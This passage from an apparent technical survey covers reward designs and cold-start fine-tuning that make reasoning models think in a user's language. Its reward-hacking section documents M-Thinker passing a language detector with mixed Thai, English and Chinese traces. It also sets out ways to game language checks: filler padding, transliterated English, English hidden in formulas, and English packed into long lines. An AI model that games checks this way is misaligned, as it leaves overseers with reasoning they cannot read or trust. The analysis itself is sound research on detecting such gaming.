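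PCS treats each line of the trace as a step. A program removes the mathematics, and langdetect labels what remains of each line. Lines that contained only mathematics get no label. The score for the whole trace is its step-level consistency:

step-level consistency = steps in the target language / steps in any language

If a trace has six lines in Korean, two in English and two with only formulas, its consistency is 6/8, or 75%, because formula lines are not counted. Long and short lines count equally, so a model could raise its score by putting much of its English on one line, but the team found no sign of this in its models.

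The reward compares this score with a threshold:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with consistency at or above the threshold | 1.1 |
| Correct, with consistency below the threshold | 1 |
| Wrong, in the right format and without repetition | 0.1 |
| In the wrong format or repetitive | 0 |

The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, the program checks how many of the correct, well-formatted responses reach it. If at least 90% do, the threshold rises by 10 percentage points, up to a final value of 95%. The nine increases take at least 360 of the run's 600 training steps. The team first fine-tuned the model on English reasoning with 30% of the lines translated, so its traces were mostly English at the start of the run. The share in the target language grew gradually, reaching 95% to 99% of the reasoning steps by the end.

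The bonus is only 0.1, so it cannot offset a large loss of accuracy. Reasoning in the target language earns more reward than reasoning in English only if it is more than 90% as accurate. A model that reasons much worse in Korean would get less reward if it switched all at once. Writing a few more lines in Korean probably reduces accuracy much less, and the rising threshold never requires more than that at one time.

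To test whether the gradual increase matters, Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a continuous bonus:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + 0.1 × step-level consistency

The share of target-language steps then rose quickly, but accuracy was lower than with the rising threshold at every point in training, and only slightly higher than with a Magistral-style bonus for the whole response. The comparison with the threshold is unfair to the continuous version early in training, because the model trained with the threshold is still reasoning largely in English. The end of training is more informative, because both models then wrote almost entirely in the target language, and the continuous version was still less accurate.

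The team's explanation is that the continuous bonus makes the model change languages before it has learned to carry over its English reasoning. GRPO may contribute because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in language among correct answers, as it does with DeepSeek's reward. Suppose four correct responses have consistencies of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Under the continuous bonus, which of them become more likely depends only on language. With a threshold of 30%, all four earn 1.1 and the group has no effect on the model. The threshold removes the pressure to change languages until the next increase, so training can focus on accuracy.

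### What a wrong answer earns

For comparison, Dobler and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, and added 0.5 for the right format and 0.5 for the right language only if the answer was correct. *LANG* (2026) gives 1 if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. The table lists what a response in the right format earns under each design. It leaves out length penalties and the Korean judge's language rule, and uses the final threshold for PCS.

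| Design | Correct, target language | Wrong, target language | Correct, English | Wrong, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Korean Qwen3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| M-Thinker | 1 to 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| PCS | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Dobler and colleagues | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| *LANG* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Magistral, the Korean model and M-Thinker reward a wrong answer more if it is in the target language, so when every answer in a group is wrong, training makes the target-language ones more likely. PCS, *LANG*, and Dobler and colleagues avoid this by giving a wrong answer the same reward in any language. DeepSeek's word-share reward gives wrong answers the most, because they can still get a full point for language.

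Some evidence suggests that bonuses for wrong answers are risky. Dobler and colleagues limited theirs to correct answers after early experiments in less common languages, where training collapsed or the model learned to satisfy the format reward at the expense of the task. The Korean model's first run failed in a similar way. Both failures involved the format reward, but a language bonus for wrong answers would also let a model increase its reward without solving the task.

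The restriction weakens the language reward on hard questions. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hard problems when it reasons in English and 10% when it reasons in Korean. Under Dobler and colleagues' reward, English responses earn 0.30 on average and Korean responses 0.20, so training favors English. If the model instead solves 90% in English and 80% in Korean, the gap is still 10 points, but the average rewards are 1.35 and 1.60, so training favors Korean. This reward favors Korean only when the model is more than three-quarters as accurate in Korean as in English. Magistral's reward slightly favors Korean in both cases, because it does so whenever Korean accuracy is less than 11 points below English accuracy.

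Giving the bonus only for right answers also makes the target language harder to establish when the model rarely uses it, because a rare Korean trace with a wrong answer receives no bonus. Dobler and colleagues left out model-language pairs in which fewer than 2.5% of the initial traces were in the target language. After fine-tuning, M-Thinker's smallest model gave no fully Korean responses to the Korean test questions, but it still went on to reach 98%. Its reward favored any Korean response over any English one, which probably helped.

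### Graded or all-or-nothing, large or small

DeepSeek's reward and the continuous version of PCS are graded, so every additional word or step in the target language raises the score. The other designs are all-or-nothing. For a trace with 17 Korean lines and 3 English ones of similar length, DeepSeek's formula gives about 0.85. A whole-response classifier would probably label the trace Korean and give it the full reward, leaving no incentive to translate the three English lines. PCS with a threshold would give the bonus while the threshold is at 80% and withhold it at 90%. However, an all-or-nothing reward tolerates the occasional technical term, which a graded one penalizes.

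The size of the language reward matters most when the model is much better at reasoning in English. In the Ukrainian example, where the gap is 50 points, Magistral's reward would still favor English, while M-Thinker's would not. But when Zhang and colleagues scaled up the language term in a soft reward to match M-Thinker's, it still performed worse than their full method. They attribute the difference to the strict language condition and the judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a soft bonus of 0.1 largely effective on 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, so a small reward can be enough when the model has first learned to reason in the target language.

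None of these designs removes the model's underlying weakness in the target language. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that adding a 0-or-1 fastText reward to a method called polyGRPO raised consistency in most languages but lowered accuracy, most of all in languages with little training data. Dobler and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy. Their models kept 94.9% of traces in the training language, and models rewarded for English reasoning were only 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate on average. The difference was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German.

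### Languages missing from the training problems

A reward for using the right language can teach a model to follow the user's language or just to use one language. When Dobler and colleagues trained models on problems in a single language and tested them in others, 51% of the traces were in the training language, 35% in the language of the question and 9% in English. Models trained on eleven languages at once consistently followed the language of the question, even when they had not been trained on it.

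Models trained on several languages can also keep to languages they weren't trained on, with exceptions. Mistral reports that Magistral could reason in arbitrary languages after training on translations into only six. After one round of training, the 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker passed the language test on over 99% of responses in Spanish and Vietnamese, which were not among its five training languages, but on only 85% in Arabic. The smallest M-Thinker's pass rate in Arabic fell from 33% after the first round to 11% after the second.

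## How a language reward can be earned without readable reasoning

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. With a language reward, the result is shallow compliance, where the trace passes the language check but remains unreadable. The best-documented case comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues, who trained their own copies of M-Thinker, the model that receives −1 for a response in the wrong language. They gave one copy a competition problem in Thai, asking for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a finite decimal expansion.

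The response reaches the correct answer, but its Thai sentences repeatedly switch to English phrases such as "reduced form" and to the Chinese words for "must" and "does not satisfy". A reader would need to know all three languages to follow it. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran langdetect on the whole response, and it labeled the text Thai with a probability of 0.9999995. Their PCS model answered the same question in Thai, except for the formulas and one English gloss, "terminating decimal".

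### Why langdetect missed the mixing

As in the earlier example of a text that was 60% Thai, a probability near 1 shows only confidence in the label. Langdetect's source code, which the Linux distribution Debian publishes, shows another reason a mixed text can get a high probability. Before classifying a text, the program counts its Latin and non-Latin letters, and deletes the Latin ones if the text is not mainly in the Latin alphabet. That is sensible for a Thai web page with a few English brand names, but it can also remove the English from a mixed trace.

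Thai is also the only language in langdetect's list that uses the Thai script, so every Thai letter sequence is strong evidence for Thai. A few scattered Chinese words cannot outweigh hundreds of these sequences. Langdetect also stops examining a text once one language passes 0.99999, so a mixed text can end with a value like 0.9999995, almost the same as a pure one's.

M-Thinker's apparently stricter rule, which requires that langdetect find no second language, can still pass mixed-language text. This is because langdetect reports a second language only if its probability exceeds 0.1, and a language can make up far more than a tenth of a text without reaching that probability.

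By default, langdetect also ignores everything after the first 10,000 characters. A model could in principle write that much in Thai and then continue in English. No one has reported this, but many of the traces that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 were longer than 10,000 characters. Developers can prevent it by classifying each trace in pieces, although the labels are less reliable for shorter pieces.

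### Why mixing earned more

A correct M-Thinker response that passes the language check receives a reward of 1 plus the judge's agreement score. The judge checks only whether intermediate results match, so explaining them in English or Chinese doesn't lower the reward as long as langdetect still labels the trace Thai.

Suppose a model's pure Thai responses are right 50% of the time, with an average agreement of 0.6 when they are right. Its mixed responses are right 70% of the time, with an agreement of 0.8. If both kinds pass the language check, their average rewards are:

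- pure Thai: 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80
- mixed: 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26

Without the judge, the averages would be 0.50 and 0.70, so mixing would still earn more from accuracy alone. In this example, the judge more than doubles the gain from mixing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the mixing to the judge's reward, because the language check failed for M-Thinker but largely worked with a small whole-response bonus. However, M-Thinker also differs from that method in its penalty of −1. Zhang and colleagues trained a version without the judge, but they measured its consistency only with langdetect, so their results can't show whether the judge's reward caused the mixing.

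Any reward that compares meaning across languages carries a similar risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a reward for producing text close in meaning to a reference. It measures closeness with a multilingual embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. The designers expected that mixed-language text might score well, so they added a check that the output uses only the target language's script:

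reward = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × (1 if the script is consistent, otherwise 0)

A mixed output can outscore a consistent one only if its similarity is at least two-thirds of a point higher, which should rarely happen because similarity normally lies between 0 and 1. The check doesn't catch text in the right script but the wrong language.

### How much of M-Thinker's output was mixed

A single trace could be an exception, so Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the percentage of responses that were correct and had at least a given share of their steps in the target language. The problems came from MMATH, a multilingual collection of mathematics problems, many from competitions.

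| Method | At least 80% of steps | At least 95% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| Small whole-response bonus | 31.6% | 27.2% |
| PCS | 37.9% | 34.3% |

M-Thinker and PCS are about equal at the looser standard, but at the stricter one M-Thinker loses two-fifths of its successes while PCS loses about a tenth. The test favors PCS because its training used the same step-level measure, with a final threshold of 95%. But training with the small bonus, like M-Thinker's training, did not use that measure, and its score fell by only 4.4 points. M-Thinker's 15.3-point drop therefore probably reflects real language mixing.

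The 4-billion-parameter copy of M-Thinker did especially badly in French. It answered 36.5% of the problems correctly, but only 10.1% of its responses were both correct and at least 90% French by this measure.

In *AdaMame*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested the original 1.5-billion-parameter M-Thinker models on grade-school mathematics problems. They used the detector Lingua to count traces that contained more than one language. In M-Thinker's training languages, 77.3% of traces mixed languages after the first round of training and 92.1% after the second. Zhang and colleagues used a different detector, langdetect, and the consistency they measured rose from 99.2% to 99.5% over the same two rounds.

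The exact level of mixing is uncertain. Ki and colleagues counted a trace as mixed if Lingua found any second language, even a single English label. By that standard, the model mixed languages in 52.0% of its traces before M-Thinker's training. Reviewers who read responses for Zhang and colleagues found mixing in 29% of those from the smaller model. Both figures are far above the 0.5% of responses that failed langdetect's test.

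A coarse language check does not always lead to mixing. AdaMame, Ki and colleagues' training method, also bases its language reward on a single label for the whole response, yet mixing in the training languages fell from 18.9% to 16.8% during reinforcement learning. AdaMame has no judge comparing traces with English solutions. Its model had also been trained first on fluent traces in the target languages, so it may have had less to gain from borrowing English.

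### Padding

A model could raise its score under DeepSeek's word-share reward by padding its reasoning with filler in the target language, though no one has documented a model doing this. A 400-word trace with 200 words in the target language scores 0.5. If the model adds 600 words of filler in the target language, the score rises to 800/1,000, or 0.8, but the 200 foreign words remain. Each further gain takes more filler, and to reach 0.95 with 200 foreign words, the trace would need 3,800 words in the target language.

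A whole-response classifier is easier to satisfy, because enough filler in the target language can change the label. M-Thinker's Thai trace shows what such filler might look like. It copies the full question at the start and later quotes parts of it again, so much of its fluent Thai comes from the question. This copying isn't evidence of padding, because models often restate a problem without any language reward, but it does make the Thai label more likely.

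Developers can limit padding with penalties for length and repetition. Lee and colleagues set a loose length limit for their Korean model, whose responses averaged 1,500 to 2,000 tokens and could have grown fourfold without penalty. But response length stayed flat throughout training, which suggests that the model did not pad. Padding would have earned it little extra reward, since nearly all its responses already passed the language check.

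The repetition detector for PCS looks for a line of at least 20 characters that occurs 20 times, a line of more than 50 characters that occurs 10 times, and shorter sequences that recur 20 times. These rules catch a model stuck in a loop but would miss filler that varies, such as the same question restated in a dozen ways. A low length limit would catch more of this filler but could also cut short the reasoning that a hard problem needs.

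### English in another alphabet

A program that identifies languages by their script checks only the letters in a word. If a model spelled "the answer is six" in Ukrainian letters, as "зе ансер із сікс", the program would count four Ukrainian words. A trace written this way would earn the full reward for reasoning in Ukrainian, although readers of either language would find it hard to read.

A spelling-based classifier would not necessarily do better. Langdetect has only one plausible label for text in Thai letters, whatever the words mean. For Cyrillic text it has several, including Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, and might output the right one by chance.

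Transliteration of this kind is only a theoretical exploit so far. A model is unlikely to produce it during training, because long passages of English written in Thai or Ukrainian letters are probably rare in the text it learned from. The model would also have to reason well in that form, or the loss of accuracy would cancel the gain in language reward.

Counting words by script can also give a readable trace no credit. Many people write Hindi in Latin letters, and a program that counts words in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, would score their Hindi 0. The method fails completely for French, which shares the Latin alphabet with English, so a trace entirely in English would score 100%. Japanese and Chinese also share characters. Ki and colleagues show a Japanese trace that repeatedly slips into Chinese phrases, and many of the characters in those phrases also occur in Japanese.

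Identifying each word by its spelling or from a dictionary would separate French from English and reject most transliterated English. But a single word gives a classifier little evidence, and even three words can be ambiguous. Langdetect's page on PyPI, a catalog of Python software, gives the example "Otec matka syn" ("father mother son"), which langdetect identifies as Slovak with a probability of 0.57, Polish with 0.29 and Czech with 0.13. Since all three exceed 0.1, the phrase would fail M-Thinker's single-language test whichever of the three languages was required.

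Lingua's documentation (Docs.rs, *lingua 1.8.0*) warns that most language detectors need fairly long texts and give inadequate results on very short ones. The same problem appears in reasoning traces, where *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports consistently lower compliance with the target language when classifying individual tokens rather than sentences. The paper suggests this is likely because single tokens are hard to identify and because sentences can contain borrowed or quoted words.

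### Text that disappears before scoring

Before scoring the language, Lee and colleagues' published code removes everything between dollar signs, which mark formulas in LaTeX, or between backquotes, which mark code. A model could write English sentences in either place, perhaps as comments in a program, and still earn the full language reward if the remaining text were Korean.

No one has shown that a model puts English inside formulas to avoid a language check. The Thai trace includes a fraction with the English labels "number of favorable" above the line and "total number" below it. A few such labels do little harm, but a check that ignores text inside formulas could also miss whole paragraphs written there.

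The rule can also delete ordinary text, because a dollar sign may introduce a price. If a Korean trace mentions a $40 tie and a $200 total, the program removes the words between the two dollar signs.

One remedy is to extract the words from formulas and code comments and score them with the rest of the trace. The program would then have to distinguish English words from function names and variables, which often look the same. Another is to limit how much of a trace can be formulas and code, but that would penalize programming solutions that need a lot of code.

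### Traces with hardly any words

If a program removes the mathematics before scoring, a trace can get a perfect score with very little text. When the target language is Korean, one Korean line among fifty lines of formulas gives a step-level consistency of 100%. Under DeepSeek's formula, a trace whose only word is in the target language scores 1. A mathematician might be able to follow the formulas alone, but most readers would need an explanation of why each step follows.

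If a trace contains no words, the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the program needs a rule for this case. The code from Lee and colleagues returns no score if the response is empty or langdetect fails, so such a response probably earns no language reward. A program that gave full marks by default would reward the model for leaving out all explanation.

The threshold reward in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* required a minimum length, but a model could meet it on every problem with the same eleven-word sentence. A much higher minimum would encourage padding on problems that need only a line or two of working.

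Short traces can also have other causes. The traces of Ki and colleagues' final 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 297 characters, compared with 903 in the examples used to fine-tune it. The language reward does not explain most of this difference, because the fine-tuned model already averaged 411 characters before reinforcement learning, and a version trained afterward on accuracy alone averaged 317.

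### English on one long line

PCS counts long and short lines equally, so a trace with 500 words of English on one line and nineteen short lines of Thai could still reach the highest threshold, 95%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked whether their model had learned this trick by examining the longest line of each response on MMATH. These lines averaged 223 tokens in French, compared with 178 for a model trained on accuracy alone, and 220 in Portuguese, compared with 169. The Thai lines were not longer than the other model's. Langdetect assigned the target language to at least 96.7% of the longest lines in every language, and DeepSeek-V3 classified only 0.7% to 1.6% of them as mixing languages.

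DeepSeek-V3's answers are better evidence than langdetect's, given what langdetect missed in the Thai trace. They make it unlikely that PCS packed English into its longest lines, but the test did not cover the other lines. Weighting each line by its length would remove the incentive to pack English into long lines, because a 500-word line would count far more than a five-word one.

Neither measure detects mixing within a line. If a line has seven Thai words and three English ones, langdetect will usually label it Thai. A trace made up entirely of such lines could score 100%.

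Ki and colleagues use a stricter measure, the language confusion pass rate, which combines two tests:

- In the line test, a trace passes only if every line is in the target language.
- The word test covers the traces that passed the line test. For languages such as Thai and Korean, a trace fails if it contains English words that don't normally occur in that language. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it fails if it contains characters from another script.

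The final score is the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, so it is low if either rate is low. Some traces that pass under a whole-response label fail under this measure. For example, one Korean solution about cookie calories has stray pieces of English attached to Korean endings and the word "information" in place of a Korean word. It scores 1.0 on the usual whole-response measure and 0 on the stricter one.

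The stricter measure also misses some mixed language. An English word in a French line passes the word test because its letters are Latin. A Chinese word in a Korean line passes because the test checks only for English, a limitation Ki and colleagues acknowledge.

Longer traces are also more likely to fail the line test, even when they don't mix languages. If a detector mislabels 1% of lines, a pure trace of 5 lines passes 95% of the time, but one of 60 lines passes only 55%. M-Thinker's traces averaged 5,937 characters after the second round, about twenty times as many as AdaMame's. M-Thinker's pass rate of below 1% on the grade-school problems in its training languages therefore probably overstates the difference between the two models. On the same measure, one unmodified model scored 88.5% in German on one set of arithmetic problems and 1.6% on another, a gap that language mixing alone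 can hardly explain.

AdaMame's results also show that a larger reward does little to reduce mixing that the detector misses. The method multiplies the reward for a correct answer by up to 1 + β if Lingua labels the response as being in the question's language. On the grade-school problems, raising β from 1 to 5 increased the smaller model's pass rate only from 69.8% to 71.6%, and its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.3%. The pass rate rose more in one other test, from 78.7% to 88.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell by about three points.

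### A language model as judge

A capable language model that reads the whole trace could notice filler, transliterated English and sentences inside formulas, all of which a word counter can miss. Lee and colleagues had their judge check the language during training, while Wang, Liu and colleagues used a model to look for mixing only after training.

Using a judge during training takes a lot of compute because it must read every response the model generates. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that waiting for M-Thinker's judge noticeably slowed training. A smaller judge needs less compute, but the model may end up worse than with no judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the DeepSeek-V3 judge with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, M-Thinker gave correct answers in the right language on 32.9% of problems, compared with 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3 and 34.4% with no judge. This judge compared solutions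 rather than identifying languages, but an unreliable language judge could harm training in the same way.

The judge's instructions matter as much as its ability. M-Thinker's judge was a strong model that could probably have recognized the mixture of Thai, English and Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues asked it only to compare intermediate results and used langdetect to check the language.

### Penalties for text that readers would accept

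A stricter check rejects more unreadable traces, but it also rejects more readable ones. Korean programmers write "API" in Latin letters, and a Thai mathematics student may know "gcd" as the function name for the greatest common divisor. Under a rule that allows no foreign words, a Thai trace with one "gcd" fails just as a wholly English trace does, while a word-share reward deducts only a little for it.

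Penalizing these terms could encourage transliteration. Many English words, including "computer", have accepted Korean spellings that read naturally, but a less familiar abbreviation could be harder to recognize in Korean letters than in its original form. A program that counts scripts would reward both kinds of transliteration equally.

In their main evaluation, Wang, Liu and colleagues required only 90% of steps to be in the target language, to allow for stray foreign words and detection errors. A trace can therefore also pass with its decisive steps in English, if they make up no more than a tenth of the total. Developers could instead exempt a list of accepted terms, but they would need a separate list for each language and subject, and a model could still combine the permitted terms into passages that only an English reader would understand.

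## Cold-start fine-tuning on readable traces

The rewards described so far score whatever the model writes, so they can only reinforce readable traces that it already produces. Cold-start fine-tuning teaches the model to write such traces before reinforcement learning begins, by training it on solved problems whose traces are readable and in the right language.

### A new starting point under the same reward

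Supervised fine-tuning lowers the following loss on each example:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the example response, and p is the probability the model gives that token based on everything before it. Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026), in *TÜDÜM*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish and computed this loss from the tag that opens the trace onward. The wording of the trace therefore affects training directly, whereas an accuracy reward does not depend on it.

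Once reinforcement learning starts, the reward guides training and the fine-tuning examples are no longer used. In the earlier Ukrainian example, half of the sixteen responses were in English, and under an accuracy reward the advantages added up to +4 for English and −4 for Ukrainian. If fine-tuning leaves only one English response, which is right, and fifteen Ukrainian ones, of which four are right, the English response has an advantage of +1.48 and the Ukrainian responses add up to −1.48. The pressure toward English is weaker because there is less English to reinforce, but it disappears only if all sixteen responses are in Ukrainian or if English loses its lead in accuracy.

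The starting mix of languages may outweigh a language reward. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base, one of Dobler and colleagues' models, wrote 51.1% of its responses to Chinese questions in Chinese and 24.0% in English. After training with a reward for English, it wrote 90.2% in Chinese and 2.8% in English. One possible explanation is that Chinese was already more common. Another is accuracy, since the reward favors Chinese whenever English answers are correct less than three-quarters as often as Chinese ones.

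Reinforcement learning may also achieve little if the model is too weak in the target language. Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* that reinforcement learning alone brought limited gains in models that lacked an inherent ability to reason in Korean, so they turned to fine-tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the team turned R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces into examples for its successor:

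1. The team gathered thousands of varied reasoning problems. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes repeated attempts differ.
2. The team kept responses with a correct answer and a readable format. A mathematics program, SymPy, compared the answers, and simple rules removed repetitive and mixed-language traces.
3. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, rewrote the traces in a more natural style. Its instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."
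4. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution to follow each trace, because R1-Zero had given only the bare answer.
5. Human annotators checked the results for quality and consistency.

The annotators had also set the style by rewriting some of the traces by hand in a conversational tone. The team used these as examples in the prompt for the language model that rewrote the rest. For trivial questions such as "1 + 1 = ?", DeepSeek-V3 wrote brief traces itself, so that the model trained on them would not learn to deliberate at length over easy sums.

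The translation instruction also corrects traces written entirely in the wrong language, which a filter for mixed languages lets through.

DeepSeek calls its motive "primarily product-driven", since users find a trace more engaging when it reads like a person thinking in the first person. R1's traces use "I" more often than R1-Zero's, which mostly used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to its own engineering. It also says that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential that human habits of reasoning would limit. The recipe was therefore designed to make traces pleasant to read, which is a different goal from making the reasoning easy to check, though it helps with that too.

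### Fine-tuning in other languages

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their Korean model on 30,000 examples, only about 5,000 of which had reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 generated these traces in response to Korean prompts in mathematics, science and programming. The fine-tuned model's language score was already close to the maximum, which may be partly because the starting model's developers had altered it to produce less unwanted Chinese.

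Fine-tuning barely changed the Korean model's accuracy on most tests. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 60.0% on Korean general knowledge and from 56.1% to 60.4% on programming. It fell from 76.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem.

Changes this small may be due to chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned models on about 118,000 examples, mostly Greek, half of them with reasoning traces. It repeated one training run three times, changing only the random seed, and the average score was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, but the traces were in Greek in all three runs. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 traces was in Greek, even for Greek questions. Afterwards, each of the released models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time.

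The Turkish model lost more accuracy. Bingöl and Türkoğlu used 15,991 examples, of which 60% were mathematics and 32% science. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the mathematics traces, and the team kept those that were in Turkish and reached the right answer:

| Stage | Mathematics examples left |
|---|---|
| Successful generations | 12,368 |
| Reasoning in Turkish | 10,876 |
| Correct answer | 9,574 |
| After removing duplicates | 9,566 |

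The original model tended to switch to English on hard problems. Bingöl and Türkoğlu report that fine-tuning mostly stopped this, but the figures they give for the change measure response length, not language. Fine-tuning also lowered the average score on six tests from 81.7% to 75.8%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, Turkish, format and length, then raised it to 78.1%. The AIME 2024 score rose above its original level, from 82.2% to 86.7%, but the other five scores stayed below theirs.

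Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of examples for *ReasonXL*. They translated over 2.5 million English examples, including the traces, into each of four languages. They then trained two models that had reasoned only in English, separately for each language. The table gives the share of traces in the target language after fine-tuning and the average accuracy on six tests at each stage. After reinforcement learning with a language reward, all traces were in the target language.

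| Model and language | In target language after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, German | 96.5% | 63.5% | 55.8% | 63.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Italian | 96.2% | 64.9% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Spanish | 78.3% | 66.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B, French | 95.8% | 64.5% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, German | 87.3% | 59.9% | 42.6% | 60.7% |
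| OpenThinker3-7B, Italian | 92.0% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 64.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Spanish | 72.5% | 69.9% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, French | 80.9% | 67.9% | 45.4% | 58.7% |

The paper was previously titled "Shifting LLM Reasoning Language Without Sacrificing Performance". Gurgurov's model card for the Spanish model, *OpenThinker3-7B-SFT-GRPO-ES*, still cites that title, although the model ended 12.3 points below its starting accuracy. The current version of the paper claims full recovery only for German and Italian. In those languages, OpenThinker's mathematics and science results remained three to four points lower, but better scores on knowledge and reading tests made up the difference. After reinforcement learning, the models also received a system prompt that the earlier versions did not have, which may account for part of the recovery.

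These results suggest that the number of training examples affects the language of the traces less than one might expect. About 5,000 traces were enough for the Korean model, but after training on 2.5 million, OpenThinker still produced more than a quarter of its Spanish traces in another language. The comparison is loose because the models, languages and measures differ.

### Examples that mix languages on purpose

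For their PCS method, Wang, Liu and colleagues built mixed-language traces rather than trying to make the first traces readable. They used a small translation model, TranslateGemma-4B, to translate a random 30% of the lines in English traces, then combined these examples with 500,000 ordinary English ones.

Each translated line still states a step from the original English solution, so the model can practice the target language without writing a whole argument in it. The method also doesn't need a stronger model that already reasons well in Thai or Korean. But the fine-tuned model mixes languages by design, and its traces become readable only if the later rewards raise the share of the target language. The cold start and the reward therefore depend on each other much more than in DeepSeek's recipe.

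### Whether the habit survives reinforcement learning

When DeepSeek tested its language reward, a model trained without the reward became less consistent in its language, even though it had learned from the same cold-start data as R1. This suggests that the effect of a cold start can fade.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found a much steeper decline in a comparison model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 500,000 English examples and 10,000 examples in each of five other languages, with traces entirely in those languages. After fine-tuning, 59–97% of the model's reasoning steps on competition mathematics were in the target language, depending on the language. Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone reduced this to 0–3%. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the share fell from 71–99% to 4–10%.

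The fine-tuned model's results in French help explain this. It answered 25.3% of the French problems correctly, but only 2.9% of its responses were both correct and at least 90% French. Most of its correct answers therefore came from traces that were less than 90% French, and an accuracy reward reinforces those traces.

In the Greek experiment, the habit survived reinforcement learning without a language reward, and 98.2% of the model's traces were still in the right language. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, English responses were probably rarer when reinforcement learning began, because the Greek model's training data was mostly Greek, while 91% of the examples in the other experiment were English. Second, reasoning in English had a smaller accuracy advantage. The best fine-tuned version of the Greek model scored 76.5% on Greek questions, almost the same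 as the 77.2% of the original model, which reasoned in English. The calculation at the start of this section predicts little pressure toward English when both its share of responses and its accuracy advantage are small.

The same habit can be hard to switch off. When the Greek team's fine-tuned models were explicitly told to think in English, they did so less than half the time, and reinforcement learning raised that rate by only 9.1 percentage points.

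### Copied openings and tone

Fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing every token of an example, so it can learn the style of a good trace more easily than how to reason. The first words matter most for language, because each later token depends on what precedes it. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-4B by starting the trace with the equivalent of "Okay" in the question's language. Without any further training, the share of target-language steps on competition problems rose from 6–10% to 89–97%.

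On a second mathematics test, the same insertion cut accuracy from 63.8% to 12.8% in Japanese and from 67.4% to 34.6% in French. One word was enough to set the language of a trace, but it did not improve the reasoning. A fine-tuned model could likewise get much of its consistency score by learning how traces in the target language begin.

Models also pick up the tone of their examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a model fine-tuned on another model's traces with one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The fine-tuned model often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the other almost never used. The paper suggests that these words accompany a more active search for alternatives. They could also be mere imitation, since a model can write "wait" and then continue as before, and counting the words cannot distinguish the two explanations. Imitation does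 not always explain the word "wait", however, because R1-Zero began to use it frequently without any examples to copy.

A model can also copy the length of its teacher's responses. Bingöl and Türkoğlu's teacher model wrote within fixed token limits, and after fine-tuning, the student's average response on a Turkish knowledge test fell from 1,266 words to 404. On AIME 2024, the share of cases in which the student ran out of room for thinking fell from 15.6% to 2.2%. Bingöl and Türkoğlu warn against attributing the change to Turkish, because the student probably learned the teacher's shorter style at the same time.

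Learned habits can also spread to tasks where they don't belong. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the Turkish model's score dropped from 88.6% to 72.9%, and reinforcement learning recovered only two points. Examples built around system prompts had made up only 4% of the training data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a similar side effect in models fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning changed many more token choices than reinforcement learning did, and reasoning phrases appeared in responses to ordinary requests such as writing an email. That comparison did not involve a change of language, but it makes the Turkish model's drop less surprising.

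### Translationese

A model that learns from translated traces may also learn translationese, wording that follows the source language too closely to sound natural. In *ReasonXL*, one English trace about black holes begins "Okay, I need to figure out which of these options is correct". The German version begins "Okay, ich muss herausfinden, welche dieser Optionen", which follows the English clause by clause. The German question before it has a grammatical error, "Welcher der folgenden Aussagen" instead of "Welche". A language classifier would still label both the question and the trace as German.

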